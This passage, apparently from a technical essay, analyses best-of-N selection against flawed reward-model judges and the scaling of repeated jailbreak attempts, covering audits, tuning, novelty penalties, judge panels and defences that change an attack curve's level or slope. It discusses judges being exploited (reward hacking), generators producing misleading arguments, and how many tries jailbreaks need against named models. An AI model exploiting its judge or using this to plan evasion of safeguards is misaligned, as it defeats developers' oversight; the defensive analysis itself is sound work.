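The audit also needs a better judge than the one used for selection. If the auditor misses nine exploits in ten, a clean audit has to be ten times as large to support the same bound, and if the auditor shares the judge's error completely, no audit is large enough. An auditor who wrongly flags 1 sound answer in 1,000 will also flag about 300 of the 300,000, and somebody more reliable has to examine them. Ideally, the developer would use such an auditor for selection too, but it will usually be too slow or expensive to score every candidate.

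Winning answers are harder to audit than ordinary ones because the first judge scored them highest. If the auditor shares some of that judge's weaknesses, it will miss a larger share of the exploits among winners than it would in a test on ordinary answers.

### Stopping at the peak

For common mistakes, the developer can try to find the N at which true quality peaks. On a single prompt, the peak has a simple interpretation. Differentiating the density of the winner's percentile, N u^(N−1), with respect to N multiplies it by 1/N + ln u, and ln u averages −1/N among the winners. The rate at which average quality changes with N is therefore

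Cov(true quality, ln u),

calculated over the winners at that N. More candidates help as long as the higher-scored winners tend to be better than the lower-scored ones. At the peak that tendency disappears.

Khalaf and colleagues compare selection to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, and they recommend hedging against the judge's overestimates. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best N for best-of-N, or the best λ for a softer version that picks candidate i with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 the choice among the N candidates is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

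Like the audit, HedgeTune needs true scores as well as the judge's. It also optimizes average quality, which even a serious failure may hardly change if it happens once in 10,000 answers. An exploit too rare to appear in the tuning data has no effect on the chosen setting. Tuning therefore can't replace a cap on rare harms.

### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to lower the score of answers on which the judge is probably unreliable. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. Its prediction error is small for familiar kinds of answer and large for unfamiliar ones, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from each answer's score.

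They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates per problem. The predictor had been trained only on answers to school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
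| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the penalty prevents most of the decline, though accuracy still falls 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two sets, the best method ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical answer, so the improvement there did not come from correcting the score.

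Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a set format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without that format first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. If the automatic checker reads only answers in the set format, choosing typical answers will raise measured accuracy even when it doesn't improve the reasoning.

The penalty also depends on design choices that are hard to tune without known answers. A larger predictor matched the reward model's representations more closely but was worse at detecting exploits, because it could predict unusual answers too. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's representation with that of a random network, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their method in the same test.

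Answers that look ordinary get little or no penalty, and they are the most likely to fool a person. After training like that of Wen and colleagues, the generator may routinely produce misleading arguments, and a predictor fitted to its answers would then treat those arguments as familiar.

Yu and colleagues argue that an earlier method by Huang and colleagues is too cautious because it limits every departure from the generator's usual answers, including good ones. Sriraman and Block note that, in practice, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than that method, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. They propose penalizing selection only where it makes answers more than M times as likely as before, and prove that with the right setting performance no longer declines as N grows. If the penalty forbids any excess over M, the highest-scoring policy is a quantilizer,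 which draws evenly from the top 1/M of answers.

### Second verdicts and panels

Judging the winner again removes only noise in the verdict. Suppose a system ran every request twice and released an answer only if the model complied both times. At the repeat rates given earlier (46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro), an attacker would need roughly 2.2 times as many tries on Sonnet and 6.7 times on Gemini. If that factor were the same for every request, the fitted curves imply that the success rate at 10,000 tries would fall from 78% to about 73% on Sonnet, and from 50% to about 33% on Gemini.

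A second judge that makes different mistakes can do more. Suppose that two judges have the same p on each request but err independently on each variation, and that a try must get past both. Each try then succeeds with probability p², so a request that got through once in 1,000 tries now gets through once in a million. The success rate after 10,000 tries against the pair is about the same as after 100 tries against one judge, which for two judges like Sonnet would be about 40%.

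This is close to a best case, because real judges also share errors on particular texts. Even in this case, the second judge helps least on the requests where the first is weakest. A request with a p of 1 in 2 still gets past both judges once in four tries on average.

Averaging a panel's scores has a similar limit when the highest-scored answer is selected. If each judge's errors have the same variance and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average of k judges' scores has ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times the variance of a single judge's error. At ρ = 0.7, five judges still leave 76% of the variance, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 70%.

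### Replacing or retraining the judge

A new judge helps only to the extent that its stable errors differ from the old one's. In the jailbreaking data, two models' rankings of request difficulty typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8, nearly as closely as the rankings from two runs on GPT-4o-mini. Chance variation between runs therefore lowers the measured correlations between models. If every model's rankings are as reliable as GPT-4o-mini's, correcting for this variation raises the range to roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A developer who replaces one conventionally trained model with another should expect largely the same requests to be easy to jailbreak.

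The ranking for the model with circuit breaking correlated less with the others, at 0.3 to 0.5, or about 0.4 to 0.6 after the same correction. The attack failed on almost half of the requests to this model, and those requests tied for last place in its ranking, which can lower a correlation by itself. But the attack also failed on half of the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Hughes and colleagues singled out only the circuit-breaking model as less similar. A judge trained by a different method is therefore probably a better replacement or addition than one from a different company.

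These correlations concern whole requests. The same request can be easy to jailbreak on two models even if different misspellings of it work on each, so a particular variation that worked on the old judge may fail on the new one.

Retraining the judge on exploits that people have found removes those stable errors but may leave others. Yu and colleagues point out that developers can easily collect examples of good answers but can't list every way to exploit a judge. An audit of n answers will usually reveal any kind of exploit that occurs in more than 3/n of answers. Retraining on the exploits it reveals leaves the rarer kinds, which a later search with a much larger N may find.

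### Defences that change the level or the slope

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with examples of compliance. The commenter who asked Hughes and colleagues about defences and the exponent had heard that defences against this attack change only the level of the curve. The researchers agreed that this was true of adversarial training, which trains the model on known attacks.

A defence that only lowers p, the probability that a single try succeeds, can reduce successful attacks less than hoped. If it divided p by ten for every request on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10,000 tries would succeed about as often as 1,000 do now, lowering the success rate from 78% to 63%. Limiting attackers to 1,000 tries would have the same effect, provided that they couldn't spread their attempts over several accounts.

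It is hard to measure whether a defence changes the exponent if the exponent also changes with the number of tries. According to the law in *Escaping Alignment*, the exponent eventually rises by about 0.7 with each tenfold increase in tries on one of the models tested. If a defence divided every p by ten, each point on the curve would take ten times as many tries to reach. Over the same range of N, the defended model's exponent would then be about 0.7 lower, even though the defence had changed only the level.

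Comparing two curves at equal success rates avoids this problem. Success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 41% to 63% between 100 and 1,000 tries. Against Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose from 42% to 64% between 1,000 and 10,000. Over that range the curves have almost the same slope, but reaching a given success rate took about ten times as many tries against Gemini. The curves for Sonnet and GPT-4o differ in slope. Raising success from about 50% to 74% took a tenfold increase in tries against GPT-4o (from 100 to 1,000) and a 24-fold increase against Sonnet (from 250 to 6,000).

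These are different models, so the comparison can't show which defence changes the slope. The only comparison of a model with and without a defence is for circuit breaking, and it is weak evidence of a change in slope. The undefended Llama model didn't follow a power law in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, so it has no single exponent to compare.

The calculation for two judges shows when adding a classifier would change the slope. If the same requests are hard for the classifier and the model, and their errors are otherwise independent, p becomes p². The density near zero then changes from being proportional to p^(b−1) to being proportional to p^(b/2−1), which halves the exponent b. If a request's difficulty for one is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, and their exponents are equal, the pair's exponent stays about the same and only the level falls. The second combination can still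 stop more attacks at small N, because fewer requests are easy for both, so a developer shouldn't choose a defence by its exponent alone.
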